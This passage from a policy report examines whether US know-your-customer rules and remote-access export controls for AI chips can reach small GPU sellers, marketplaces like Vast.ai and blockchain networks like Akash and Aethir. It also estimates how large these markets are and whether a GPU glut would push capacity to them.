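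Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a more detailed version of the argument in 2023. They advised against using US powers over "US persons" to stop cloud companies from serving users in China. They argued that a foreign cloud company could take its American staff off the China sales team and keep selling. American companies would then bear most of the cost, and Chinese customers could still buy cloud services elsewhere.

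CSET also saw that cloud companies did not have to record where their customers were or which chips they used, so a company would be liable only if the government later discovered that it had known anyway. It concluded that cloud controls would probably be ineffective without know-your-customer duties. It thought that even with those duties, Chinese customers might rent enough uncontrolled chips to reach similar total performance.

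This reasoning fits small sellers better than Lawler's metaphor does. A chain fails if any link breaks, but a customer who needs 10,000 GPUs and finds a host with eight still lacks nearly all of them. One careless seller can undo the checks at all the others only where a single server is enough, as in many cyberattacks. Neither Lawler's statement nor the senators' mentions small sellers or marketplaces, so neither addresses this difficulty.

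The best direct argument about displacement concerns movement between countries. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) notes that Chinese companies can rent chips either in third countries or in the United States, and argues that closing only the foreign loophole would encourage them to use the American one. Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that covers only foreign data centers.

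According to Tan, Chinese companies have probably preferred data centers in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. If so, they do not treat all sellers as interchangeable, which complicates the prediction. A refused customer would weigh the risk of surveillance as well as price and quality, and could find an obscure host abroad attractive for that reason even if its machines are poor.

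People who take this view want broad definitions and few exemptions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes the Senate bill for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, includes a reply from a reader who wants cloud providers to verify their users and report them to federal authorities. The reader believes this would close the gap that let Chinese entities use restricted chips undetected. That could well be true for a large American provider, but it is much less certain for a seller that federal authorities cannot find.

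### Small sellers cannot serve the customers who matter

Egan and Heim argue that the government should look for customers who could train a frontier model, meaning a very capable general-purpose model that might have dangerous abilities. Such customers need a lot of money and many connected chips, which they could not get from a small seller without major complications. Egan and Heim do not argue that marketplaces are harmless.

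Under this scheme, a provider would keep a running total of each customer's computing and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold before the provider had completed the identity checks, it would cut off access. The government would review the threshold regularly. Better algorithms might justify lowering it, since developers could then train an equally capable model with less computing, while better defenses against misuse might justify raising it.

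Heim and Egan first suggested a threshold around the amount of computing used for GPT-4, but by the end of 2023 they supported a higher one. Their comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), backed the figure in that year's executive order, 10^26 operations. They calculated that a run of this size would take at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, at 40% of the chips' top speed, and would cost at least $350 million at $5 per GPU-hour.

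A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H100-hours. At the May 2026 price of $2.65 per hour, it would cost about $185 million, so falling prices make such a run more affordable, but it is still expensive. The 10^26 threshold is also far above the one in the remote access rule. A company with 757 H100s, one fewer than that rule's limit, would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations at the same efficiency.

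Egan and Heim expect very few customers to be near the threshold, because computing budgets differ by orders of magnitude. Most customers use a tiny fraction of it, and the few frontier developers use much more. The full checks would therefore fall on a handful of customers and on large providers such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. They accept that less advanced models can also be dangerous, and that some might help with biological or chemical weapons, but they would leave those models to other safeguards. They are also open to a tiered system, with light checks for everybody and thorough ones above the threshold.

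Heim and Egan think a provider would almost certainly notice a customer on this scale. Orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars go through sales teams, and the customer wants a single large cluster with fast connections. Chips were also so scarce in 2023 that getting more than 512 of them usually meant negotiating with the provider. This last reason would weaken in a glut, when a seller with idle machines might accept large orders with few questions. The customer would still need one fast network, so that part of the argument would still hold.

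It applies only to training, however. Heim and Egan explain in the same comment that copies of a finished model can run in many data centers, and only the chips within each small group need fast connections. A small seller is a more plausible supplier for this work, which the 2023 scheme did not cover.

#### What the authors say about evasion

Egan and Heim expect some customers to try to evade the scheme. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000, people started splitting their money into smaller transactions, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several accounts or providers. Each provider would have to check whether several of its own accounts belong to the same customer.

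Providers would have to share customer information to catch someone who uses several of them. They could use private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without revealing the rest. American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, and the authors want the government to publish guidance on this. They would rely on beneficial-owner details and government spot checks to identify who is behind shell companies. A footnote also suggests searching the dark web for "underhand resale of substantial AI compute power", which is about as close as the paper comes to discussing informal resellers.

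Comparing lists works only among companies that take part. A small seller that cannot supply anything near the threshold has no duties under the scheme and no reason to join the exchange, so nobody would see the pieces of a job that a customer placed there. As a partial answer, Heim and Egan would have the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much American cloud computing goes to each region, including rentals far below the threshold.

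According to the paper, a sudden rise in small rentals from China might mean that developers were splitting up large jobs, or that they were renting chips for small tasks to free their own for training. Small sellers could serve those tasks without anyone splitting a job. The paper leaves small customers out of the full checks but clearly treats their total rentals as worth watching.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make the most specific argument about splitting in a later paper, *Governing Through the Cloud*. They suggest setting the threshold slightly above what current models use. They reason that each new generation needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer who wanted to train a next-generation model while staying below the threshold at every provider would need more than ten providers, each with a very large cluster. Finding that many would be hard, and using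 them all without being noticed would be even harder.

The number of providers needed depends on how far above the threshold the developer wants to go. A model that takes twice the threshold would need only three, but each would have to supply two-thirds of the threshold on average, which no marketplace host and few small resellers could do. The argument is therefore strongest when applied to small sellers, even though it was aimed at customers of large ones.

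Heim and colleagues also point out that customers can fake much of what they tell a provider, while the number of chips and hours on the bill is very hard or impossible to falsify. A provider with a false name on file can still see that somebody is using 20,000 GPUs. They propose that providers track the speed of a customer's cluster as well as the total computing, which could expose a customer who trains part of a model at one company and continues at another.

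All this dates from 2023 and early 2024, before the Bureau set its limit at 758 H100s. Most small sellers hardly matter to a government that wants to find users of 48,000 chips, but a single mid-sized neocloud could be enough to supply a user of 800. The reasons for setting small sellers aside are therefore much weaker if the government wants to find users of that size.

### The rules drive customers away

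Critics of identity checks make two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that lawful customers and honest sellers pay for checks that determined criminals get around. The second is that stricter checks at regulated sellers will send customers elsewhere if they have somewhere else to go. This second complaint resembles Lawler's argument, but critics use it against the rules.

The trade group i2Coalition complained about cost, warning that the 2024 proposal would harm many kinds of internet company. In 2023, before the Bureau published the proposal, a committee of telecommunications and technology executives that advises the president had criticized the idea of checking all foreign customers. Heim and colleagues report the committee's criticism that such checks would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. They take no position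 on this criticism and limit their own proposal to frontier AI.

*House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, raises a similar concern about the bill in Congress. It warns that the bill could "significantly disrupt" the compliance operations of cloud companies, which have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export.

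Banking gives some idea of the possible cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. They argue that a scheme with a high threshold would affect very few customers. Supporters of the 2024 proposal cannot make this argument, because its identity checks have no threshold and would apply to a foreign student renting one GPU for an afternoon.

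The burden would also fall unevenly. Heim and colleagues concede that more requirements could keep smaller companies out of the market and concentrate power among the hyperscalers. The small sellers most likely to leave would presumably be the ones that tried to comply, so a rule meant to control small sellers could leave a larger share of them noncompliant.

Researchers who want checks share much of the critics' concern about displacement. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, customers who especially value privacy may leave for countries with looser rules. Heim and Egan add that American companies might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. They expect data-protection laws and the advantage of nearby servers to slow this movement at first. The extent to which customers would move is unknown, and Heim and colleagues call for research on it.

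Know-your-customer checks could also persuade foreign data center owners to buy Chinese chips instead of American ones, Tan writes, because the checks raise a data center's costs and reduce its revenue. Chinese suppliers currently have too few chips to export, so this risk is mostly in the future. If owners did switch, the United States would lose influence over the whole data center, which is a bigger loss than a few customers moving to a marketplace.

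#### Aethir's claims

At least one decentralized network, Aethir, presents itself as the alternative to regulated sellers. *Decentralized GPU Compute* (2026), a company post from February, describes the network as "immune to geopolitical risks". Aethir claims to have nearly 440,000 GPUs in 94 countries, all belonging to independent hosts. It argues that the large cloud companies expose their customers to a single jurisdiction and to "regulatory chokepoints". Aethir says its wide distribution lets it "circumvent GPU export controls", because it can serve each customer from the nearest available machines.

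In the same post, Aethir promises that it complies with local regulations. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a network that obeys the law wherever it has hosts is subject to the rules of 94 countries rather than none. Spreading machines around the world also doesn't remove them from American jurisdiction, since US export controls still apply to a covered chip after it moves to another country. The remote access rule, which took effect nine months after the post, applies to whoever possesses the chip.

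A more innocent reading of Aethir's post is that companies unable to import GPUs, or unwilling to wait for them, can rent some already installed abroad. Any foreign cloud company offers the same convenience, and for most customers it is lawful. Aethir doesn't explain in the post how it identifies customers or whether it would turn away a Chinese company that US rules restrict.

Only a small part of the 440,000 total may be suited to advanced AI. Aethir sometimes calls these machines "GPU containers" and specifies only that they include "thousands" of H100s and other high-performance chips. The post is also advertising, so it reflects what the company thinks customers want to hear, but it is poor evidence that customers have moved to Aethir to escape the rules.

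### The gap in the wider debate

The debate over cloud controls is mainly about China, and small sellers are a side issue. According to Tan, supporters of controls find it inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip while allowing customers to rent it. They also expect controls to protect American AI companies from cheaper competition and give Washington more leverage in trade talks. A Chinese company that can rent the best chips has less reason to bargain for permission to buy slightly worse ones.

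Opponents think the United States can use this threat only once and should save it. They fear that China would retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and magnets, and that foreign governments would resent American rules for data centers on their soil. Some also think leaving access open helps US intelligence, because US law allows the government to collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. If controls pushed a Chinese developer from a large American provider to an unknown host in another country, the government might lose that information and gain little control.

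The disagreement about scale is the most relevant to small sellers. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up that rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center. Tan writes that these were enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. If the chips were B200s, the rental would be almost seven times the remote access rule's threshold. It is therefore a large breach by the Bureau's standard, but a modest one for someone worried about frontier training.

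Tan draws on both sides. The review lists ways to defeat identity checks, including shell companies, disguised internet addresses and jobs spread over several clusters. It also cites government auditors who found the Bureau overstretched by hardware exports alone, so most of the vetting would fall to cloud companies. Tan would still begin with companies already on the Entity List and with very large clusters. In practice, this is close to what Egan and Heim recommend, and it would not affect most small sellers.

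### Where the views part

Parts of the disagreement depend on evidence, but more facts about GPU sellers would not resolve the part about what customer checks are for.

How much the gap matters depends largely on where spare capacity would go in a glut. A customer refused by one provider would have more places to try if owners of idle GPUs listed them on marketplaces or leased them to small resellers. If hyperscalers and large neoclouds took up most of the surplus, it would stay with companies that governments can find and supervise.

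A seller outside the rules may still check its customers, either to prevent payment fraud or because its own supplier requires it. The concern that refused customers will go to another seller depends on that seller having weaker checks, which has to be shown for each kind of marketplace and network.

The researchers and the sponsors also make different assumptions about large jobs. Heim and colleagues think it would be very difficult to divide a frontier training run among even ten big providers. If developers learn to train well over slow connections, thousands of small hosts could become useful to them, and the main reason for ignoring small sellers would disappear. Dividing the work of running finished models is already much easier.

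The rentals that Tan describes involved thousands of chips in large data centers and were legal at the time. They show that restricted companies will rent chips they cannot buy, but not that they will rent them from small sellers. A lack of known cases on marketplaces would be mildly reassuring at best, because a platform that keeps poor records leaves little evidence to find.

Finally, people disagree about whether sellers will check customers if doing so loses them business. Heim and Egan say that companies sometimes follow only the letter of the law, since their directors have a duty to seek profits. In their account of American banking, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. A GPU seller that loses customers to a less careful competitor has a similar reason to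 wait until somebody is fined.

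## How marketplaces and token networks work and what they check

If a cloud company refuses a customer, trying a marketplace helps only if the marketplace checks less. Marketplaces and token networks check identities, but mainly those of the hosts who supply the machines. Their requirements for renters range from an email address and a payment to a government identity document. A general cloud company may also require little more than an email address and a payment for a small order. The platforms also seem to have far fewer GPUs suited to advanced AI than one would expect from their own totals.

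### One rental, step by step

Vast.ai is a typical marketplace. On its page for prospective hosts, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, it sorts them into "homelabs" with one to four servers, "GPU farms" with five or more, and data centers with five or more in a professional facility.

A host who wants to rent out a server with eight H100s on Vast.ai opens an account, completes identity verification and signs a hosting agreement. The host then installs Nvidia's drivers and Vast.ai's software, and opens network ports so that renters can connect directly to the machine. Vast.ai tests the machine and labels it "verified" if it passes. *Verification stages* lists requirements such as enough memory for the GPUs and a public internet address, so the label concerns the hardware, not anyone's identity.

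The host sets the hourly rate, the storage and data traffic charges, the offer's end date, and the minimum number of GPUs per rental. With a minimum of two, four strangers could share an eight-GPU server. Once a renter accepts, the host cannot change the price or end date of that rental. Vast.ai also has a cheaper "interruptible" rental, for which renters bid against each other, and the highest bidder's job runs while the others wait.

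Renters may pay somewhat more than the host's rate because the customer price can also cover the platform's operations and support, according to Vast.ai's *GPU Hosting Earnings Calculator*. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a price guide on the website of Akash, a competing marketplace, lists interruptible H100s on Vast.ai from about $1.73 per hour. At that rate, renting eight H100s for 30 days would cost nearly $10,000.

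Each job on Vast.ai runs in a Docker container, a software enclosure with its own files, processes and network. According to Vast.ai's *Security FAQ*, containers isolate renters on the same machine from each other but give less protection against the host, who controls the machine. Vast.ai acknowledges that security varies widely between hosts and advises customers with sensitive work to encrypt their data and choose certified data centers.

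A host may be able to see what a renter is doing, but platforms have good reasons to forbid hosts from looking. Runpod, a GPU cloud that also has a marketplace tier, prohibits hosts from inspecting renters' data or analyzing their usage patterns, and removes hosts who do. This protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents hosts from doing the monitoring that Egan and Heim wanted from providers. The platform would have to do that monitoring from its own billing records.

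Renters pay Vast.ai in advance. *Billing*, another page of the company's documentation, lists card payments through Stripe and cryptocurrency payments through two other processors. Card numbers go directly to Stripe, not to Vast.ai. Vast.ai charges for GPU time by the second and credits the host, who does not have to bill the renter. Hosts have no established way to message renters.

On a marketplace of this type, the information about a rental ends up in several places:

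| | Platform | Host | Payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the renter is | Account details, plus identity documents if the platform requires them | Usually nothing | Details of the payer, if the payer used a card or a payment account |
| Where the renter connects from | Internet address used for the account | Internet address used to reach the machine | Possibly a billing address |
| What the renter used | Every machine and hour on the account | Use of the host's own machine | Only the amounts paid |
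| What the job does | Usually nothing | Possibly something, but the platform may forbid looking | Nothing |

The platform is also the only party that can easily refuse a renter. A Vast.ai host accepts whoever takes the offer and has to keep the machine running until the agreed end date. Taking it offline during a rental lowers the host's reliability score. A host who becomes suspicious of a renter can complain to the platform but has a financial reason to keep the machine online.

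Because of the remote access rule, anyone who sells advanced chips to a foreign host may want records of the host's KYC checks. A host whose renters all come through a marketplace has no such records and could only pass on what the platform collects, which may not include ownership information.

If chip suppliers treat these hosts as data centers and apply the rule strictly, either marketplaces will have to collect ownership details or their foreign hosts will struggle to buy new chips. Hosts that already have their machines can continue as before, at least until they next buy chips.

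The legal definition of a provider may be unclear for marketplaces, but Vast.ai would be easy for the US government to find. In an old fast.ai forum thread titled *Vast.ai*, the company told customers that it is a Delaware corporation with an American bank account.

### Networks on a blockchain

Akash Network matches renters with hosts through an auction on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. The renter publishes an order describing the machine they need and puts down a deposit. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, hosts, which Akash calls providers, then have about five minutes to bid. The renter chooses a bid, which creates a lease.

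The software then pays the provider from the deposit, a little with every new block of transactions, and returns the rest when the renter stops. Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* describes this as a stream of payments that stops when the job ends. On 3 November 2026, bids for an H100 ranged from $2.04 to $3.16 per hour, with a weighted average of $2.73, according to Narahari.

According to Akash Network's description of its software, the blockchain stores the requests, bids, leases and payments. It identifies the parties by wallet addresses, which are strings of characters, rather than by name. An investigator could see what a wallet had rented, from which provider and at what price. This record would last longer than the two years for which the 2024 proposal would require companies to keep theirs. To learn who controlled the wallet, the investigator would need help from someone else,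 such as an exchange that had sold the owner tokens.

Akash has its own token, AKT. Renters pay in a separate credit, ACT, which they get by destroying AKT or by paying with a card on Akash's website, Console. Providers have to lock up AKT while they have bids and leases open. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* notes that this is not permanent collateral, so a provider who leaves the network does not forfeit a standing deposit.

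A provider can refuse a customer by not bidding, though it has little basis for doing so because it sees only an order and a wallet address. It could check the address against the US sanctions list, but most wallets belong to people who are not on it. Renters can choose a provider on much better information, because they can restrict their orders to "audited" providers, which have passed a security audit.

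Regulators could still approach the operator of the Console website. Console must have one, because card payments require a merchant account, and that operator could identify customers and turn some of them away. The operator controls only the website, though, and the blockchain does not depend on it. The people who maintain the blockchain's software can also change its rules. Javed's *Q4 2025 Report* describes a major upgrade that Akash deployed in the last quarter of 2025, along with AkashML, a new service that runs AI models for customers. An upgrade could in principle add an identity requirement, but its supporters would have to persuade the network to adopt it, and some users probably chose the network because it had no such requirement.

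AkashML is a more conventional business. Its customers pay to have an AI model answer their questions, without renting a machine. Whoever runs the service could identify its customers much as any other online service does. The 2024 proposal would probably not require this, since AkashML's customers do not install anything.

Aethir describes a different design, in which it sells to business clients, matches them with hosts and uses its token, ATH, to book computing time. If that is accurate, someone at Aethir deals with the client before the client gets a machine, and could ask for identification or refuse the order. The blockchain would then serve mainly for bookings and payments.

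"Decentralized" can therefore mean that many people own the machines, that no company does the matching, or both. A regulator could treat a network like Aethir much like an ordinary marketplace, once it had worked out whose law applied. Akash's auction is closer to the hard legal case, in which there is no company between host and renter. But even Akash has a website that takes cards, which some customers will presumably use for convenience.

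### Who has to show identification

Platforms check their hosts quite thoroughly. Runpod's *Community Cloud host program* requires KYC verification from every host, and larger hosts must also sign a provider agreement and a service-level agreement. By April 2026 Runpod had closed this tier to new hosts, though existing ones could continue. Vast.ai checks data centers more extensively, much as a bank would check a new business client. According to an undated company page, *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, it compiles documents on each data center's identity, ownership structure and source of funds.

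The platforms have commercial reasons for this. They pay hosts, and customers trust hosts with their data. Hosts are also few enough to check. Vast.ai claims more than 120,000 customers but by its count had only about 1,400 hosts in June 2026. Business customers who ask about compliance usually want to know whether their data will be safe, so Vast.ai offers them the data centers' security certificates and a consultation with its compliance team.

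Checks on renters vary more. Some marketplaces require only a confirmed email address and a payment before the first rental, while others ask for documents. MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (March 2026) require both hosts and renters to confirm an email address and a phone number, upload a government-issued ID and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. MicroDC is a small marketplace, so size alone does not prevent a platform from writing such checks into its terms. The terms do not show how strictly MicroDC applies the checks or how many customers give up at that step.

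Sanctions screening often consists of a promise by the customer, which does not verify anything. ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* archives the relevant clause from Runpod's terms, last updated on 5 May 2026. Users declare that they are not on a US sanctions or export-control list, that nobody on such a list owns or controls them, and that they are not in an embargoed country or acting for someone who is. Runpod can close the account of a user who lied, and the user may also have broken US law.

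The clause names Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and three occupied regions of Ukraine as embargoed. It does not name China, because the United States embargoes arms sales to China but not general trade. A Chinese company with no links to a listed person could therefore sign truthfully, and renting a handful of GPUs would usually be lawful. The remote access rule came out six months after this version of the terms. To apply it, a platform would have to ask where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a declaration about sanctions does not cover.

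SF Compute, another GPU marketplace, has a broader clause that allows use only as US export, sanctions and arms-trade laws permit. Such a clause automatically covers new rules, but it leaves the customer to work out what those rules require and gives the platform no information about the customer.

#### Comparison with larger clouds

For small orders, bigger companies may be only slightly stricter than marketplaces. DigitalOcean, a general cloud company, says in its payment instructions that it verifies certain payment methods by authorizing a $0 charge. This confirms that the payment method works, which protects DigitalOcean against some kinds of fraud. The company also accepts cryptocurrency, so that option is not unique to marketplaces. Commenters told the Commerce Department that checks at other cloud providers were similarly light.

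Sellers check customers more closely as orders grow. A company that rents a thousand GPUs for a year from a neocloud negotiates a contract, and the neocloud wants to know whether the company can pay. Because so much money is at stake, the neocloud learns a great deal about its direct customer even without a KYC rule. A marketplace that rents out single machines by the second has much less reason to investigate anyone.

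The comparison depends on how many GPUs the refused customer wanted. Someone looking for eight may face roughly the same questions everywhere, so the checks would give them little reason to prefer a marketplace. Someone looking for 800 would avoid much of the scrutiny by renting a few at a time, if enough were available and such small lots were useful to them.

#### What a payment already shows

Banks have to identify the people they issue cards to. If a renter pays by card, an investigator with the right legal papers can trace the payment through the platform and the payment company to the bank, and usually get a name. This requires no new system and identifies the renter much more reliably than an email address does.

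A card payment is a weak substitute for the checks in the Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal. The platform learns only that the payment went through. The bank knows the cardholder, who may be an employee or agent of the real customer, or the victim of a theft. The proposal would also require providers to identify a customer's beneficial owners, and a card in the finance manager's name does not show who owns the company.

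According to Arnold & Porter, the proposal would also have providers decide when to give an unverified customer a restricted account while they investigate further. A seller that relies on payment alone has no such stage, because it accepts the customer as soon as the money arrives.

When a customer pays in cryptocurrency, a payment processor or an exchange may have identified them, though how thoroughly depends on the company and the country. If the customer sends tokens directly from a wallet, the transaction contains no name.

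Payments reveal more about large customers. Renting enough H100s to pass the remote access threshold costs nearly $50,000 a day. A payment company would probably ask about a new account that spent this much, if only because it might have to refund the money. But it would be looking for fraud, and a Chinese AI company that can pay its bills would not be committing fraud by renting the chips.

### How large these markets are

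Vast.ai says it had more than 17,000 GPUs in over 500 locations in June 2026. With 1,400 hosts, that is about 12 GPUs per host. The company also reports over 700,000 rentals a month, or about 41 per GPU, so most rentals must be short. Many of the machines are gaming computers, and the total does not show how many GPUs are data-center grade.

CCIR's *Vast.ai Observatory* (2026) collects Vast.ai's listings every three hours, and in early May it was finding 1,762 offers at a time, across 12 types of chip. An offer may be for one GPU or a whole server, and a machine that is already rented may have no offer. The count therefore cannot confirm the company's GPU total, but it fits a marketplace with thousands of GPUs better than one with hundreds of thousands.

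One large AI company can have as many GPUs in a single room as Vast.ai has on its whole marketplace. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists about 16,000 A100s in Meta's Research SuperCluster. The A100 is Nvidia's data-center chip from the generation before the H100. There are millions of data-center GPUs in the world, so even if every GPU on Vast.ai were an H100, the marketplace would hold well under 1% of the total.

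The same 17,000 GPUs look more significant when compared with the remote access threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. If they were all H100s, their combined performance would be 22 times the threshold. But a customer who wanted 758 H100s, about enough to reach the threshold, would need more than 60 hosts of average size, and whether a job can run across so many owners' machines is a separate technical question.

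#### Akash by the numbers

Akash is much smaller, and its public records make it easier to measure. *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that Akash's console data showed 61 active providers with 249 GPUs, 119 of them active, on or shortly before 23 June 2026. If all 249 had been H100s, they would have totaled a third of the remote access threshold.

If "active" means that someone was renting the GPU, more than half of the network's GPUs were idle while renters elsewhere were struggling to find any. Some were probably old or consumer models, and customers may also have distrusted the sellers or disliked the auction. They did not treat Akash's spare GPUs as a replacement for sold-out ones, and a customer refused elsewhere might not either.

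In an independent test for the ClusterMAX 2.0 review of GPU providers, Nanos, Nishball and Patel (*Akash Network*) tried to rent a single H200, the successor to the H100, on Akash. They could not get an H200 or an H100. They then asked for older AMD chips and for Nvidia gaming cards that the website offered, but still had no machine after a few hours. Supply seems to have improved since, as there were H100 bids on the network in November 2026. Nanos and colleagues thought Akash could raise its rating quickly if it fixed the critical problems.

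Akash's revenue is a better guide to how much computing it rents out than its list of machines. Renters spent $3,154,814 on the network in 2025, according to Akash Network. At $2.73 an hour, that would have bought about 1.16 million GPU-hours on H100s, enough to run 132 of them all year, though some of the money went on ordinary processors and cheaper GPUs. A customer who rents 1,024 GPUs for 90 days uses about 2.2 million GPU-hours, nearly twice as many.

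In the same figures, "deployments", or orders for computing, rose from 553,848 in 2024 to 3,135,110 in 2025. Akash attributes the jump to AI agents that start short jobs and then release the machine. But new leases rose by only 2%, to 126,025, so the number of leases per 100 deployments fell from 22 to four. Most of the additional orders apparently never became rentals, so they are poor evidence of demand.

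Akash's business may have shrunk since then. *Latest Akash Network (AKT) News Update* (2026) reports that lease revenue fell by 45% in the first quarter of 2026, to $253,250, although the number of leases rose. The figures are second-hand, from a web summary of a report by the research firm Messari. If they are right, Akash was earning about a third of its 2025 average.

#### The very large claims

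Aethir claims nearly 440,000 GPUs, about 25 times Vast.ai's total, but there does not seem to be an independent count. It says that only thousands of them are high-performance chips. If all of them were H100s, hosts would have had to spend about $14 billion, at about $32,000 per GPU for an H100 server.

Aethir also says it has over 150 clients and partners. If its GPU total is right and those clients used all of it, they would average more than 2,900 GPUs each. More likely, much of the capacity is idle, or a "GPU container" is less than the name suggests.

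io.net, another decentralized network, claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026. The figure comes from a blog article, *Akash Network pitches the homenode thesis*, which notes that io.net's utilization is opaque. The article is not a strong source. It gives Akash about 18,000 active leases, while Akash's own report counts 1,330 active deployments at the end of 2025. The two terms do not mean quite the same thing, but that hardly explains a difference of this size.

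Token rewards give hosts a reason to exaggerate their hardware. If a network pays hosts for being connected, a host can earn tokens from a machine that nobody wants to rent. A dishonest host might register the same card twice or make a cheap card report itself as an expensive one. The network has to test the hardware to prevent this, but it also has a reason not to be too strict, because a high GPU count attracts customers and token buyers. Revenue is harder to fake than the GPU count, though a network could in theory rent machines from itself.

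The subsidies can be large compared with what renters spend. Javed reports that Akash returned 1.6 million AKT of unused provider incentives to its community treasury in late 2025. At the June 2026 price of $0.73, those tokens would be worth about $1.2 million, more than a third of renters' spending on the network in 2025. It is mildly reassuring that Akash did not use these incentives, because it could have spent them on machines without customers.

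Ordinary marketplaces are not much more open about how many of their GPUs customers rent. Runpod, for example, does not publish its utilization. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, examined GPU providers' public listings on 5 November 2026 and confirmed availability for 57% of listings for the RTX 4090, a gaming card, compared with 30% for the H100 and 15% for the newer B200. Sarı warns that these are percentages of catalog entries, not physical machines, and that marketplace turnover can change them even when nobody has added a chip. They still suggest that gaming cards are the easiest to rent at short notice.

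## Whether a glut would move capacity to these sellers

Marketplaces have so few GPUs that even a small share of the chips in large data centers would greatly increase their capacity. A glut could provide that share, but only if the owners of idle machines preferred marketplaces to their other options. Large numbers of GPUs have lost their customers several times since 2022, but there is little sign that marketplaces took in much of the spare capacity.

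### The owner's choice

Suppose a small neocloud has 64 H100s in eight servers, and the customer renting them leaves. The company can wait for a better offer, sign a long contract with a large buyer at a low price, list the servers on a marketplace, or sell them.

Prices from October 2025, when H100 rents were at their lowest, roughly show what each choice is worth. A one-year contract paid about $1.70 per GPU-hour, and on-demand rentals cost $2.20 to $3.00, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. This comparison assumes that electricity, repairs and other costs that stop when a machine is off come to 30 cents per GPU-hour, and that a marketplace keeps a quarter of what the renter pays.

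The contract then leaves the owner $1.40 for every hour of the year. On the marketplace, the owner keeps $1.65 of the $2.60 hourly price after the platform's cut and running costs, but only for the hours that someone rents. The marketplace earns the owner more only if the GPUs are rented more than about 85% of the time.

Few machines would be that busy in a glut, so an owner who can get a contract should usually take it. Some owners will not be offered one and will have only the marketplace. Suppose the marketplace price falls to $1.00 and renters use the GPUs 30% of the time. The owner keeps 45 cents per rented GPU-hour, or about $76,000 a year for all 64 GPUs. That is a poor return on servers that cost about $2 million, but it is better than leaving them idle.

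Leaving a GPU idle until rents recover is rarely worth it, even for an owner who correctly expects the recovery. An owner who left an H100 idle from October 2025 until March 2026, when one-year contracts reached $2.35 an hour, would have given up about $5,100. The extra 65 cents an hour would have earned back only about $3,300 by the following October. Renting the machine out for short periods in the meantime would have been better, so marketplaces suit owners who think a fall in rents is temporary. Owners who expect a long glut have more reason to lock in a contract.

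Selling brings in cash, but buyers of used servers offer less because rents are low. The chips also stay on the market, and the new owner, who paid less for them, can make a profit at rents that would have lost the old owner money. Small hosts and resellers could then afford H100s, though large cloud companies can buy used servers too.

### What holds owners back

SemiAnalysis writes that many neoclouds had spare machines before late 2025 and cared most about keeping them in use. They wanted to earn what they could before the next generation of chips pushed rents down further. To keep the machines in use, they mainly offered cheaper contracts. Most GPU rentals by value are contracts of three months or longer, and the capacity that providers rent out for shorter periods is often what is left over.

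One reason is that neoclouds borrow against their long contracts. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, cites a Bloomberg report that banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave, secured by GPUs and backed by a contract with Meta. Marketplace income changes from hour to hour, so it would be a poor basis for such a loan. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000* notes that smaller operators also need customers whose terms match their repayment schedules.

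If the customer leaves anyway, the lender will probably prefer a little marketplace income to none. It could also repossess the servers and sell them, and where they end up would then depend on who buys them.

Owners of large clusters have another reason to avoid marketplaces. They have paid for a fast network, which is worth most to a customer who rents the whole cluster. An owner who rents three of 64 servers to marketplace customers until a fixed date cannot offer all 64 to one customer before then.

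Whole clusters may also be holding their price better than smaller lots. Elon Musk claimed in late November 2026 that rents were still rising for large, complete training clusters but falling for lots of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk was defending price cuts at SpaceX, which now rents out GPUs on a huge scale, so his claim is not neutral evidence. If he is right, an owner who splits a cluster into lots that small moves it into the weaker part of the market.

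The marketplaces add obstacles of their own. A new host has no track record to attract renters, and the penalty for withdrawing a machine early makes a marketplace awkward for an owner hoping for a better customer. Wear is probably a smaller concern because, although heavy use shortens the life of fans, power supplies and GPUs, an idle GPU will also lose value as newer chips come out.

These obstacles matter least to an owner with a few servers, no loan and no expensive network. A glut would probably bring many such owners to marketplaces before it brought a neocloud with 10,000 GPUs.

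### Large buyers and token rewards

The main reason to doubt that a glut would move capacity to marketplaces is that large AI companies would take any big surplus first, if the price were right. They need enormous amounts of computing and can rent a whole data center in one deal.

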